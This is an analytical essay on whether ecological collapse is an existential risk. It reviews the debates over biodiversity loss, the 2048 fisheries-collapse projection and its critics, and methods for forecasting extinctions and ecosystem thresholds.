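*Ecological Collapse is not an Existential Risk* cites the Netherlands as a country that has lost most of its nature and thrived. The country retains 28% of its original biodiversity by one index and 15% by another measure, and it has the fifth-highest income per person in Europe. A footnote adds that tree plantations have not turned into dustbowls, and neither has sagebrush country that invading grasses have reduced to eight plant species. These cases show that people can live well in places with few species. But the world as a whole cannot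 import food, timber and animal feed from ecosystems elsewhere, as a rich country can.

### An earlier exchange

Forum users had already argued about this in response to a report on the work of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. One asked how biodiversity loss could threaten humanity's survival and gave three reasons to think the risk was negligible.

One argument against expecting a human catastrophe is that the Eocene, a warm period that began about 56 million years ago, had thousands fewer genera than today, and that at current rates it would take at least 200 years to fall back to that level. Many new species emerged in the Eocene, so people might not fare badly in a similar world. This is a reasonable point about whether life can flourish with fewer genera, but the Eocene's animals did not have to feed eight billion people. Its genera are also known only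 from fossils, which miss many.

The sceptic's second reason was that ecosystems usually deteriorate gradually, which gives people time to notice the costs and change course. Field experiments largely support the claim that deterioration is gradual, but the costs are harder to notice when the damage takes decades to show, as with extinction debt. The third reason was that people depend on local ecosystems, so extinctions in a place like Hawaii matter little elsewhere, and other regions can learn from them.

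The centre's staff did not claim that biodiversity loss could directly end humanity. One researcher called sudden ecosystem shifts a contributor to existential risk, since they might weaken societies or make other disasters worse. One of the centre's directors agreed that the evidence for such shifts was limited and said that a project to review it had struggled to find enough. But the director thought the subject deserved a small share of the centre's effort, because nobody knew the plausible worst case or how biodiversity loss might interact with climate change. The director also cited an estimate that inaction could cost 7% of world income a year in lost benefits from nature. The sceptic answered that bad taxes are costly too, and that every political and economic problem contributes to existential risk in this sense.

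The disagreement was therefore about the size of an indirect effect. If the chance of a catastrophic war this century were 5% and ecological damage raised it by a tenth, to 5.5%, the added half a percentage point could easily exceed any direct risk from losing species. Nobody knows the chance of such a war or how much ecological damage would raise it, so neither side could show that the effect was large or negligible.

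### Feedbacks and double whammies

The sceptic pointed out that a paper the researcher had cited goes against the claim. In *Existential risk due to ecosystem collapse* (2018), Peter Kareiva and Valerie Carranza reviewed the nine planetary boundaries and judged six of them, including biodiversity, unlikely to threaten civilisation. They thought that losing 90% of species could plausibly be apocalyptic, but that nobody was forecasting it. They considered losing half plausible and tragic, but if the number of species in each place stayed steady because species from elsewhere replaced the losses, as on the ten islands, they could see no mechanism that would end civilisation.

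The steady local numbers come from surveys, and some ecologists dispute how representative these are, since many come from Europe and North America and few record what happened when farmers first cleared the land. The argument about mechanism is sound where replacement happens, but it hardly applies to a fishery or a forest that nothing replaces.

Kareiva and Carranza worried more about climate change, fresh water and ocean acidification than about species loss. People have usually solved environmental problems that caused immediate harm and did not make themselves worse. A food shortage does not make people eat more, and after the London smog of 1952 killed about 12,000 people, Britain soon passed laws against air pollution. The harm from climate change comes decades after the emissions that cause it, and warming can cause further warming by releasing more carbon dioxide, for instance from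 burning forests.

Another concern is what the ecologist Robert Paine called a "double whammy", two stresses that hit together and do far more damage than either would alone. In 2012 a heatwave in India increased demand for irrigation and air conditioning, and the electricity grid failed, cutting off more than 600 million people when they most needed cooling. In 2017 record rain after a five-year drought damaged the spillways of California's Oroville Dam, and about 190,000 people had to leave their homes. A larger case could involve coral and oyster reefs, which protect coasts from storm waves. Acidification may destroy them just as storms grow stronger and the sea rises.

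The reef example blurs the paper's distinction between harmless species loss and dangerous acidification, because much of the danger would come from losing corals. That loss could lead to coastal flooding even if no coral species went extinct.

Kareiva and Carranza describe the probability of an apocalypse as "vanishingly small" but do not estimate it. Their examples show how stresses can combine, but all stop far short of civilisational collapse. The Oroville Dam held, for instance, and India restored its electricity within days.

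### Two institutional warnings

Governments plan for harm well below the end of civilisation. The UK Government's *National security assessment on global ecosystems* (2026) judged, with high confidence, that every critical ecosystem is on a pathway to collapse, which it defined as irreversible loss of function. It was much less sure when. For the ecosystems that matter most to Britain, it saw a "realistic possibility", meaning a chance of about 40 to 50%, that collapse would begin from these dates:

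| Ecosystem | Collapse could start from | Time the change would take |
|---|---|---|
| Coral reefs, South East Asia | 2030 | 10 years |
| Boreal forests, Russia and Canada | 2030 | 40 to 100 years |
| Himalayas | 2030 | 50 to 1,000 years |
| Amazon rainforest | 2050 | 50 to 100 years |
| Congo Basin | 2050 | Uncertain |
| Mangroves, South East Asia | 2050 | Uncertain |

The collapse of the forests would thus take decades even after it began. The government expected severe damage to these regions to displace millions of people, reduce harvests and increase competition for food. Britain imports 40% of its food and some of its fertiliser, and the government thought it was unlikely to maintain its food supply under such competition without much greater resilience. Wagner proposes fertiliser and irrigation for worn-out soil, which is fair as long as trade continues, but China and Morocco dominate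 the production of phosphorus for fertiliser.

The government called the assessment a reasonable worst case and "not a scientific report". Officials consulted 81 experts, who voted on which features of an ecosystem would matter most to Britain, such as the scale of impact and the speed of collapse, but not on how likely collapse was. In *Global biodiversity loss, ecosystem collapse and UK national security*, a briefing for members of parliament, Ares, Morter and Bolton (2026) caution that the assessment is not comparable to the peer-reviewed reports of the main international scientific panels. They also quote a minister who described it as "not a prediction". The assessment uses some evidence loosely, presenting average declines in wildlife populations of 73% and 68% as separate findings when they come from different editions of the Living Planet Index.

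The government published the assessment in January 2026 after a freedom of information request. Ares and colleagues report that, according to The Times, a longer internal version warned of conflict between China, India and Pakistan that could lead to nuclear war. The government declined to comment. A water dispute between nuclear powers is the kind of indirect route to catastrophe the Cambridge researchers had in mind, but its inclusion in a planning document shows only that somebody considered it worth preparing for.

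The Global Challenges Foundation's *Ecological Collapse* (2026), a chapter in an annual report on global catastrophic risks, cites a scientific warning that crossing several thresholds could lead to the rapid collapse of most ecosystems and undermine the planet's ability to support human life. Its main historical example is the Aral Sea in Central Asia, once the world's fourth-largest lake, which shrank by 90% after Soviet planners diverted its rivers to irrigate crops. The loss ruined livelihoods and damaged health across the region.

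The Aral Sea is strong evidence that ecological damage can devastate a region, but it is not evidence of a worldwide collapse, because the damage came from a local irrigation scheme and did not spread to other continents. In an essay that accompanies the chapter, the coral scientist David Obura argues that ecological collapse hits the poorest people hardest because they depend most directly on nature. The loss of India's vultures fits this pattern, as does the loss of a reef for people who fish on it and cannot afford to buy food instead.

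### From a regional disaster to a global one

The third step of the straight-line argument is false for severe regional harm, because hundreds of thousands of people can die after an ecological collapse that adds nothing to the extinction count. But the step is probably true for human extinction, since a small population could live on a few crops and the species that support them, and nobody has described a convincing way for species loss alone to kill everyone.

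Civilisational collapse is harder to judge. Drought has contributed to the end of some past societies, and Kareiva and Carranza cite the Pueblo culture of the North American Southwest in the twelfth century. But such societies grew most of their food nearby. Modern countries can buy grain from the other side of the world, which protects them from local failures but exposes them to distant ones. In 2010 Russia banned wheat exports after a heatwave and fires destroyed part of its harvest, and prices rose sharply elsewhere. The UK government lists the price rises among many causes of the Arab Spring uprisings that began that winter.

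The world has some capacity to absorb larger shocks. Roughly a third of its cereals feed livestock, and cereal stocks usually cover several months' use. If harvests fell by 10% for a year, people could in principle make up the whole shortfall by eating less meat and drawing on stocks. In practice, governments may hoard grain and richer buyers may outbid poorer ones, so the shortfall might still cause famine. Several such harvest failures in quick succession would be more dangerous, but how severe they would have to be to break down states and trade worldwide is unknown.

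## Forecasting a collapse that has not yet happened

Nobody has seen repeated harvest failures break down modern states and trade, so forecasters cannot learn from past cases how close such a collapse might be. They have the same problem with any fishery or forest that has never collapsed. Usually they have only a record of past changes, and the obvious step is to extrapolate from it.

### When a straight line is good enough

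Over a short enough time, almost any smooth curve is close to a straight line. Suppose yearly losses grow by a fraction g each year. Total losses after t years then exceed the straight-line forecast by a fraction of about gt/2, as long as gt is small. If yearly losses grow by 2% a year, the total is 5% above the forecast after five years, 11% after ten and 72% after 50. After a century it is more than three times the forecast.

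A forecaster who can accept an error of about 10% can extrapolate in a straight line for ten years if the rate of loss grows by 2% a year, and for 40 years if it grows by 0.5%. Even the projection that reached a mass extinction in 217 years was almost straight for its first decade.

Extrapolation also assumes that the causes of decline stay the same. Oliver and Roy (2015), in *The pitfalls of ecological forecasting*, argue that extending current trends is often inadequate because the pressures on species change in intensity and new ones emerge. Someone who extended the trend in India's vulture numbers in 1985 could not have allowed for diclofenac, because farmers had not yet begun giving it to cattle. Crossing a threshold during the forecast period can likewise make a forecast wrong, however steady the trend has been.

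### Animal counts one to five years ahead

Simple forecasts of animal numbers do well over a few years. Ward, Holmes and colleagues (2014), in *Complexity is costly*, tested 49 statistical models on 2,379 series of bird, mammal and fish data, each at least 25 observations long. They fitted the models to all but the last five years of each series, then compared the forecasts with the data from those years.

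The most accurate forecast across the whole collection was that the population would stay at its latest count. Neural networks and straight lines fitted to the logarithm of the counts were among the least accurate methods. Ward and colleagues suggest that these methods did badly because their forecasts do not start from the latest count. If a fluctuating population has just fallen to 80 and the fitted line is at 120, next year's count is more likely to be near 80 than near 120. Complex models did better only for species with regular cycles, such as pink and sockeye salmon.

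Including a real trend in a model can make its forecasts worse if the trend is hard to estimate. Suppose a population shrinks by 3% a year but also varies randomly by about 20% a year. With 25 years of counts, the estimated trend has a standard error of about four percentage points, so a forecaster could easily conclude that the population is growing. Ignoring the trend makes the five-year forecast about 16% too high, which is less than the typical random change in a single year. Chevalier and Knape (2020), in *The cost of complexity in forecasts of population abundances*, found that combining data from several places reduced the forecast error caused by model complexity but did not eliminate it.

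These results give some support to linear extrapolation of extinction counts. Assuming that next year will bring as many extinctions as this year is the same kind of forecast as repeating the latest animal count, and it may be hard to improve on over five years.

The support for forecasting no change doesn't extend to centuries. For birds, mammals and marine fish, the forecasts Ward and colleagues tested became steadily worse with each year ahead, and none went beyond five years. Random jumps partly cancel out over time, while a persistent decline accumulates. After a century, a population shrinking by 3% a year has lost 95% of its animals, and a forecast of no change is about 21 times too high. Ward and colleagues note that a trend over a whole series may say more about long-term change than about the next few years.

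### A curve that reached 100% in 2048

Fitting a curve instead of a line doesn't solve the problem. In 2006 the marine ecologist Boris Worm and his colleagues published *Impacts of Biodiversity Loss on Ocean Ecosystem Services* in *Science*. They counted a fishery as collapsed in any year when its catch was below 10% of the highest catch on record. By that measure, 29% of the species being fished had collapsed by 2003. They fitted a curve to the share of collapsed species since 1950 and extended it until it reached 100%, in 2048.

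The date depended heavily on the shape of the curve. A curve that rises with the square of the years since 1950 and passes through 29% in 2003 reaches 100% in 2048, as theirs did. A straight line from zero in 1950 through the same point reaches 100% in about 2133, and a curve that rises with the cube of the years reaches it in 2030. A forecaster has to choose between these shapes using only data below 30%.

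In letters to *Science*, Murawski et al. (2007) and other critics argued that catches are a misleading measure of how many fish there are. When a government closes a fishery to let it recover, the catch falls to almost nothing, so the fishery counts as collapsed even while the fish multiply. Hölker, Beare and colleagues (2007), in *Comment on "Impacts of Biodiversity loss on Ocean Ecosystem Services"*, objected that the projection went beyond the available observations.

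The definition also has a statistical flaw. A catch can fall below a tenth of its peak only after the peak, so collapses would become more common later in the record even if catches fluctuated at random. In *Response to Comments on "Impacts of Biodiversity Loss on Ocean Ecosystem Services"* (Worm, Barbier and colleagues, 2007), Worm's team answered that random processes could not explain the decline in catches, which was consistent with shrinking stocks. They accepted that projections are inherently uncertain but thought this one could serve as a benchmark for judging conservation.

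Branch (2008), in *Not all fisheries will be collapsed in 2048*, applied the same criteria to the same data and counted the fisheries that had not collapsed. Their number rose to about 5,600 and stayed there from 1985 to 2003. Projecting those trends forward, he found that more than half of the world's fisheries would always be in a recovered state. The share of collapsed fisheries and the number of healthy ones can rise together because people start fishing new stocks. The number of healthy fisheries is therefore little reassurance if people run out of new stocks, and they started fishing fewer new ones each year between 1970 and 2004.

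*Apocalypse in world fisheries?* argues that the 2048 forecast is technically and conceptually flawed, and that critics of fisheries management still cite it uncritically.

### What happened when people fished less

Worm then worked with Ray Hilborn, a fisheries scientist who had criticised the projection. In *Rebuilding Global Fisheries* (2009), they and their colleagues used scientific estimates of the weight of fish in the sea, and counted a stock as collapsed when it fell below 10% of its unfished weight. On that measure, 14% of assessed stocks had collapsed by 2007. The curve that ended in 2048 gives about 34% for the same year. Branch et al. (2011), also using estimates of weight, found that 8 to 14% of assessed stocks had collapsed.

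The collapsed share was still rising in 2007, so the 2006 paper was right about the direction. But Worm and colleagues found that fishing pressure had fallen substantially since the 1990s in five of the ten ecosystems they studied in detail. Fish were increasing off Iceland, California and the north-eastern United States. Governments had cut quotas, closed areas, restricted gear and reduced the number of boats. On Kenyan reefs, where local communities helped close some areas and ban beach seines (nets that catch almost everything), fish recovered and fishers' incomes rose steeply.

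Worm and colleagues also compared the sizes of 166 stocks with the size that gives the largest sustainable catch. Of the 166 stocks, 63% were below that size, with 28% fished lightly enough to rebuild and 35% fished too heavily to do so.

Recovery under management is a good reason to distrust any long projection of human pressure, because people can change what they do. The 2006 warning cannot have caused this recovery, since the cuts in fishing began in the 1990s. The curve fitted to catches up to 2003 did not account for these cuts, and some of the resulting drops in catch may even have been counted as collapses.

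The evidence of recovery has limits too. Assessed stocks are mostly in rich countries that manage their fisheries intensively, and the ecosystems in the 2009 study supplied less than a quarter of the world's catch. Some of the fishing had moved to African waters, where enforcement was weaker. Results also differed between regions, with more than 60% of assessed stocks collapsed in eastern Canada but few in the eastern Bering Sea.

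Of the 2,665 fish stocks that the United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) now tracks, 62.4% are fished sustainably, a record low, and the other 37.6% are overfished, according to Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026). The sustainable share is 2.1 percentage points lower than in FAO's 2024 report. Some of the drop could come from a change in how FAO counts, because the new total includes many stocks that it used to combine, such as 12 separate stocks of European hake. Large stocks tend to be better managed, and about 73% of the assessed catch comes from sustainably fished stocks.

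Overfishing still varies by region. Atieno (2025) reports that more than 85% of fish stocks are sustainably fished off the Pacific coast of the United States and Canada, while more than half are overfished off north-west Africa. In the United States, the number of stocks that fleets are catching too fast fell from 23 to 15, the lowest ever (Cooke, 2026, *Number of stocks on NOAA's overfishing list drops to an all-time low*).

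If the 2006 curve had been right, about 57% of fisheries would have collapsed by 2024. FAO classes 37.6% of the stocks it assesses as overfished, and the collapsed share must be well below that because an overfished stock may be far from collapse. The samples and measures differ, but the gap is too wide for the 2048 date to look plausible.

Total catch would have been an even worse guide. FAO's *SOFIA 2026* reports that the wild catch was about 92 million tonnes in 2024 and has stayed between 86 and 94 million since the late 1980s. Over that time, more and more stocks became overfished.

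A model of the fish community on Georges Bank, off New England, shows how a steady catch can hide such losses. Worm and colleagues calculated that catching 25% of the fish each year or catching 60% would give at least 90% of the largest possible catch, but at 60% almost half of the species would collapse.

### A threshold that nobody has reached

Even a perfect record of a fish population or a forest may contain no information about a threshold beyond the range of conditions it covers. A forecaster can still estimate the risk of collapse, but the estimate has to rely partly on something other than the trend.

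Suppose there is a 50% chance that a lake has a phosphorus threshold, and that the threshold, if it exists, is equally likely to lie anywhere in a certain range of pollution. Pollution has already risen through 60% of the range, and the lake is still clear. Of 100 lakes polluted this much, 50 would have no threshold and 50 would have one. Thirty of the lakes with a threshold would already have turned cloudy, which leaves 70 clear lakes, 20 of them with a threshold ahead. The chance that this lake has one ahead is 20/70, or about 29%. Five of the 20 thresholds lie in the next tenth of the range, so the chance of crossing one there is 5/70, or about 7%.

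All 70 lakes show the same trend in water clarity, such as a gentle decline, so no analysis of that trend can separate the 20 with a threshold ahead from the 50 without one.

In general, if the starting chance is p and the lake has passed through a share s of the range, the chance that a threshold remains is p(1 − s)/(1 − ps). The answer depends heavily on p:

| Starting chance of a threshold | Chance that one remains | Chance of crossing it in the next tenth |
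|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 1% |
| 25% | 12% | 3% |
| 50% | 29% | 7% |
| 75% | 55% | 14% |
| 90% | 78% | 20% |

Two people with the same data could therefore disagree twentyfold about the immediate danger. They can try to justify their starting chances with evidence from similar ecosystems. Hillebrand's team rarely detected thresholds in pooled field data, which supports a low figure for an ordinary meadow. A higher figure is reasonable for a shallow lake where researchers have identified a strong feedback. But neither kind of evidence gives a precise number.

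Each step that does not cross a threshold makes it less likely that one exists, but it also makes the next step riskier, because any threshold that does exist has fewer places left to be. If there is a 50% chance at the start that the range contains a threshold, and it is equally likely to be anywhere in the range, the chance of crossing it is 5% in the first tenth, 7% in the seventh and 9% in the last, provided that it has not been crossed earlier.

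The calculation also assumes that a lake past its threshold would already look different, although the overgrazed pasture took years to change visibly after passing its tipping point. If a lake past its threshold had a 20% chance of still looking clear, there would be about an 8% chance that this lake has already crossed a threshold and a further 26% chance that one lies ahead.

Even when each ecosystem is unlikely to cross a threshold, the chance that at least one of many will do so can be large. If 100 independent ecosystems each start with a 10% chance of having a threshold and have passed through 60% of their ranges without crossing one, each has about a 1% chance of crossing one in the next tenth of its range. The chance that at least one does is about 66%. A regional disaster somewhere is therefore quite likely, but a worldwide one is not, unless the ecosystems share pressures or feedbacks.

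### Forecasts that use more than the trend

Three other methods draw on information that an extinction count leaves out.

| Method | Data it needs | How far researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Movement between Red List categories | Repeated assessments of a whole group, such as birds | Against other projections, but hardly against later extinctions |
| Projecting from warming | Species' ranges, climate projections and assumptions about how species move | Very little, because most of the predicted losses lie ahead |
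| Early-warning signals | Long, frequent measurements of one ecosystem | In models and a few closely watched ecosystems |

### Movement between Red List categories

A species usually passes through several Red List categories before dying out, so researchers can measure how fast species are moving towards extinction before many are lost.

In an invented group of 10,000 species, 9,000 are safe and 1,000 are threatened. Every decade, 3% of safe species become threatened and 2% of threatened species die out. Twenty species go extinct in the first decade, and extrapolating that count in a straight line gives 200 in a century. But species become threatened faster than threatened species die out, so 56 go extinct in the tenth decade and the century's total is about 396. The number of extinctions per decade nearly triples even though the chances of moving between categories never change.

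Melanie Monroe and her colleagues applied this idea to the world's birds in *The dynamics underlying avian extinction trajectories forecast a wave of extinctions* (2019). They used changes in Red List status between 1988 and 2016 to calculate an implied extinction rate of 217 E/MSY, about six times the rate of recorded bird extinctions since 1500. They estimated that conservation had cut the rate by at least 40%, mainly by keeping Critically Endangered species alive.

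Such a forecast uses the decline of living species, which an extinction count misses. It still assumes that species will keep moving between categories at the rates observed over 28 years. That period is short compared with the centuries many species would take to die out, and a conservation programme or a new disease could change the rates.

Pyron, Moura and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropocene Imperilment of Ancient Diversity and Evolutionary Potential in Terrestrial Vertebrates*, extended the approach to 33,281 species of amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals. They trained a machine-learning model to link each species' threat status to its range, body size, population trend, threats and other traits. Range size was the strongest predictor. From these links they estimated each species' chance of extinction, and projected that about 5,000 species, or 15%, would die out within 500 years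 under present threats. Recorded extinctions over the last 500 years amount to 1.4% of mammal species.

Pyron and colleagues checked their results against the movements of birds between Red List categories from 1988 to 2016. Their model gave Vulnerable birds an average of 1,693 years before extinction, and the movements implied 1,691. Both figures are projections, since nobody can observe a wait that long in 28 years of records. Both also depend on Red List categories, so their close match shows consistency more than accuracy.

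The two methods disagreed about the mean time to extinction for Least Concern birds, which was 8,953 years in the model and 3,347 years from the movements. If the risk is constant, the first figure implies that about 5% of these species will die out within 500 years, and the second about 14%. The difference matters because most bird species are in this category. The projected 952 to 979 bird extinctions fall within a wide range of earlier estimates, from 226 to 1,305 over the next few centuries.

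### Projecting from warming

Another approach starts from a pressure and asks how many species it would eliminate. In 2015 the ecologist Mark Urban combined 131 studies of extinction risk from climate change. Most of them compared the climates where species now live with the climates that models project. Thor (2024), in *What is the damage function and associated tipping points for conservation*, a report for the charity adviser Founders Pledge, found that a simple formula closely matches Urban's curve:

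share of species at risk (%) = 0.725T² + 2.162

T is global warming in °C since pre-industrial times. The share is about 5% at 2 °C and 16% at 4.3 °C. A straight line through the values at 0.8 °C and 2 °C would give less than 10% at 4.3 °C. The formula also gives 2.2% with no warming, which makes no sense as a prediction. The formula is therefore best read as a summary of the curve within the range of the studies.

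Urban's results depended strongly on what the studies assumed about species. Thor reports these approximate figures for 5 °C of warming:

| Studies included | Species at risk |
|---|---|
| All studies | 20% |
| Only studies of species found nowhere else | 40% |
| Only studies that included more widespread species | 10% |
| Only studies in which species cannot move | 40% |
| Only studies in which species can move into adjoining habitat | 15% |
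| Only studies in which species die out after losing 80% of their habitat | 40% |

Assuming that species die out only after losing all their habitat made the curve almost straight, so its steepening is partly a result of modelling choices. A well-known 2004 study had put the risk at 2 °C as high as 19% even if species could move freely, almost four times Urban's figure.

Urban's 2024 update, *Climate change extinctions*, combined 485 studies and more than five million projections. It found that extinctions would accelerate if warming passed 1.5 °C, and that the highest emissions would threaten about a third of species. Combining more studies narrows the statistical uncertainty but does not remove errors that most of them share, such as assuming that a species cannot survive anywhere hotter than where it now lives.

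These projections are also hard to check against events. At 1.4 °C, the formula gives a risk of about 3.6%, while less than 0.1% of named species have been recorded as extinct from any cause. This gap does not mean the forecast has failed, because the studies generally predict which species will eventually die out, not when. Extinctions lag behind their causes, so observers will not be able to confirm or refute the forecast for a long time.

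### Slower recovery as a warning

Early-warning signals come from the way an ecosystem responds to small disturbances. Near a tipping point the forces that restore it weaken, so it takes longer to recover from a dry year or a disease. The grazing model shows this clearly. On the pasture that collapses at a grazing pressure of about 2.60, the time needed to regrow half of a small loss of vegetation changes as follows:

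| Grazing pressure (c) | Vegetation | Years to regrow half of a small loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8.9 | 0.9 |
| 2.0 | 7.3 | 1.5 |
| 2.5 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| 2.59 | 5.2 | About 10 |

Vegetation falls by about two fifths over this range, while recovery becomes about eleven times slower. Researchers can look for the slowdown without disturbing the pasture themselves, because when recovery is slow, each year's measurement stays closer to the one before and random shocks add up to larger swings. Researchers found early signs of instability this way in the lake they had stocked with bass.

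Few managers can sample as often as that team did, or have a similar ecosystem for comparison. If recovery takes ten years, 25 annual counts cover little more than two recoveries, too few to measure a change in its speed. A collapse caused by a sudden shock may give no warning. The disease that killed California's sea stars came from outside the kelp forests, so the kelp need not have become slower to recover before the forests collapsed.

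An ecosystem with no tipping point can give a false alarm. The pasture on poorer land (K = 5), for example, takes more than 30 years to regrow half of a small loss at a grazing pressure of about 1.51. It declines steeply there, but without the hysteresis a forecaster might expect. More variable weather can also cause a false alarm by making swings larger.

Testing the signals only on past collapses tends to make them look more reliable than they are. A run of bad luck before a collapse can resemble a warning, as it can in the records of populations that died out. A fair test has to include ecosystems that showed the signal and did not collapse.

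When few ecosystems are close to collapse, an even larger share of alarms is false. If five of 100 ecosystems are close to collapse, a signal that flags 80% of these and 20% of the others would raise 23 alarms, of which only four would be correct.

Responding to all 23 alarms could still be worthwhile. If easing the pressure on one ecosystem costs £1 million and a collapse would cost £10 million, the response costs £23 million and saves £40 million by preventing four collapses. If a collapse would cost only £5 million, the same response saves £20 million, which is less than it costs.
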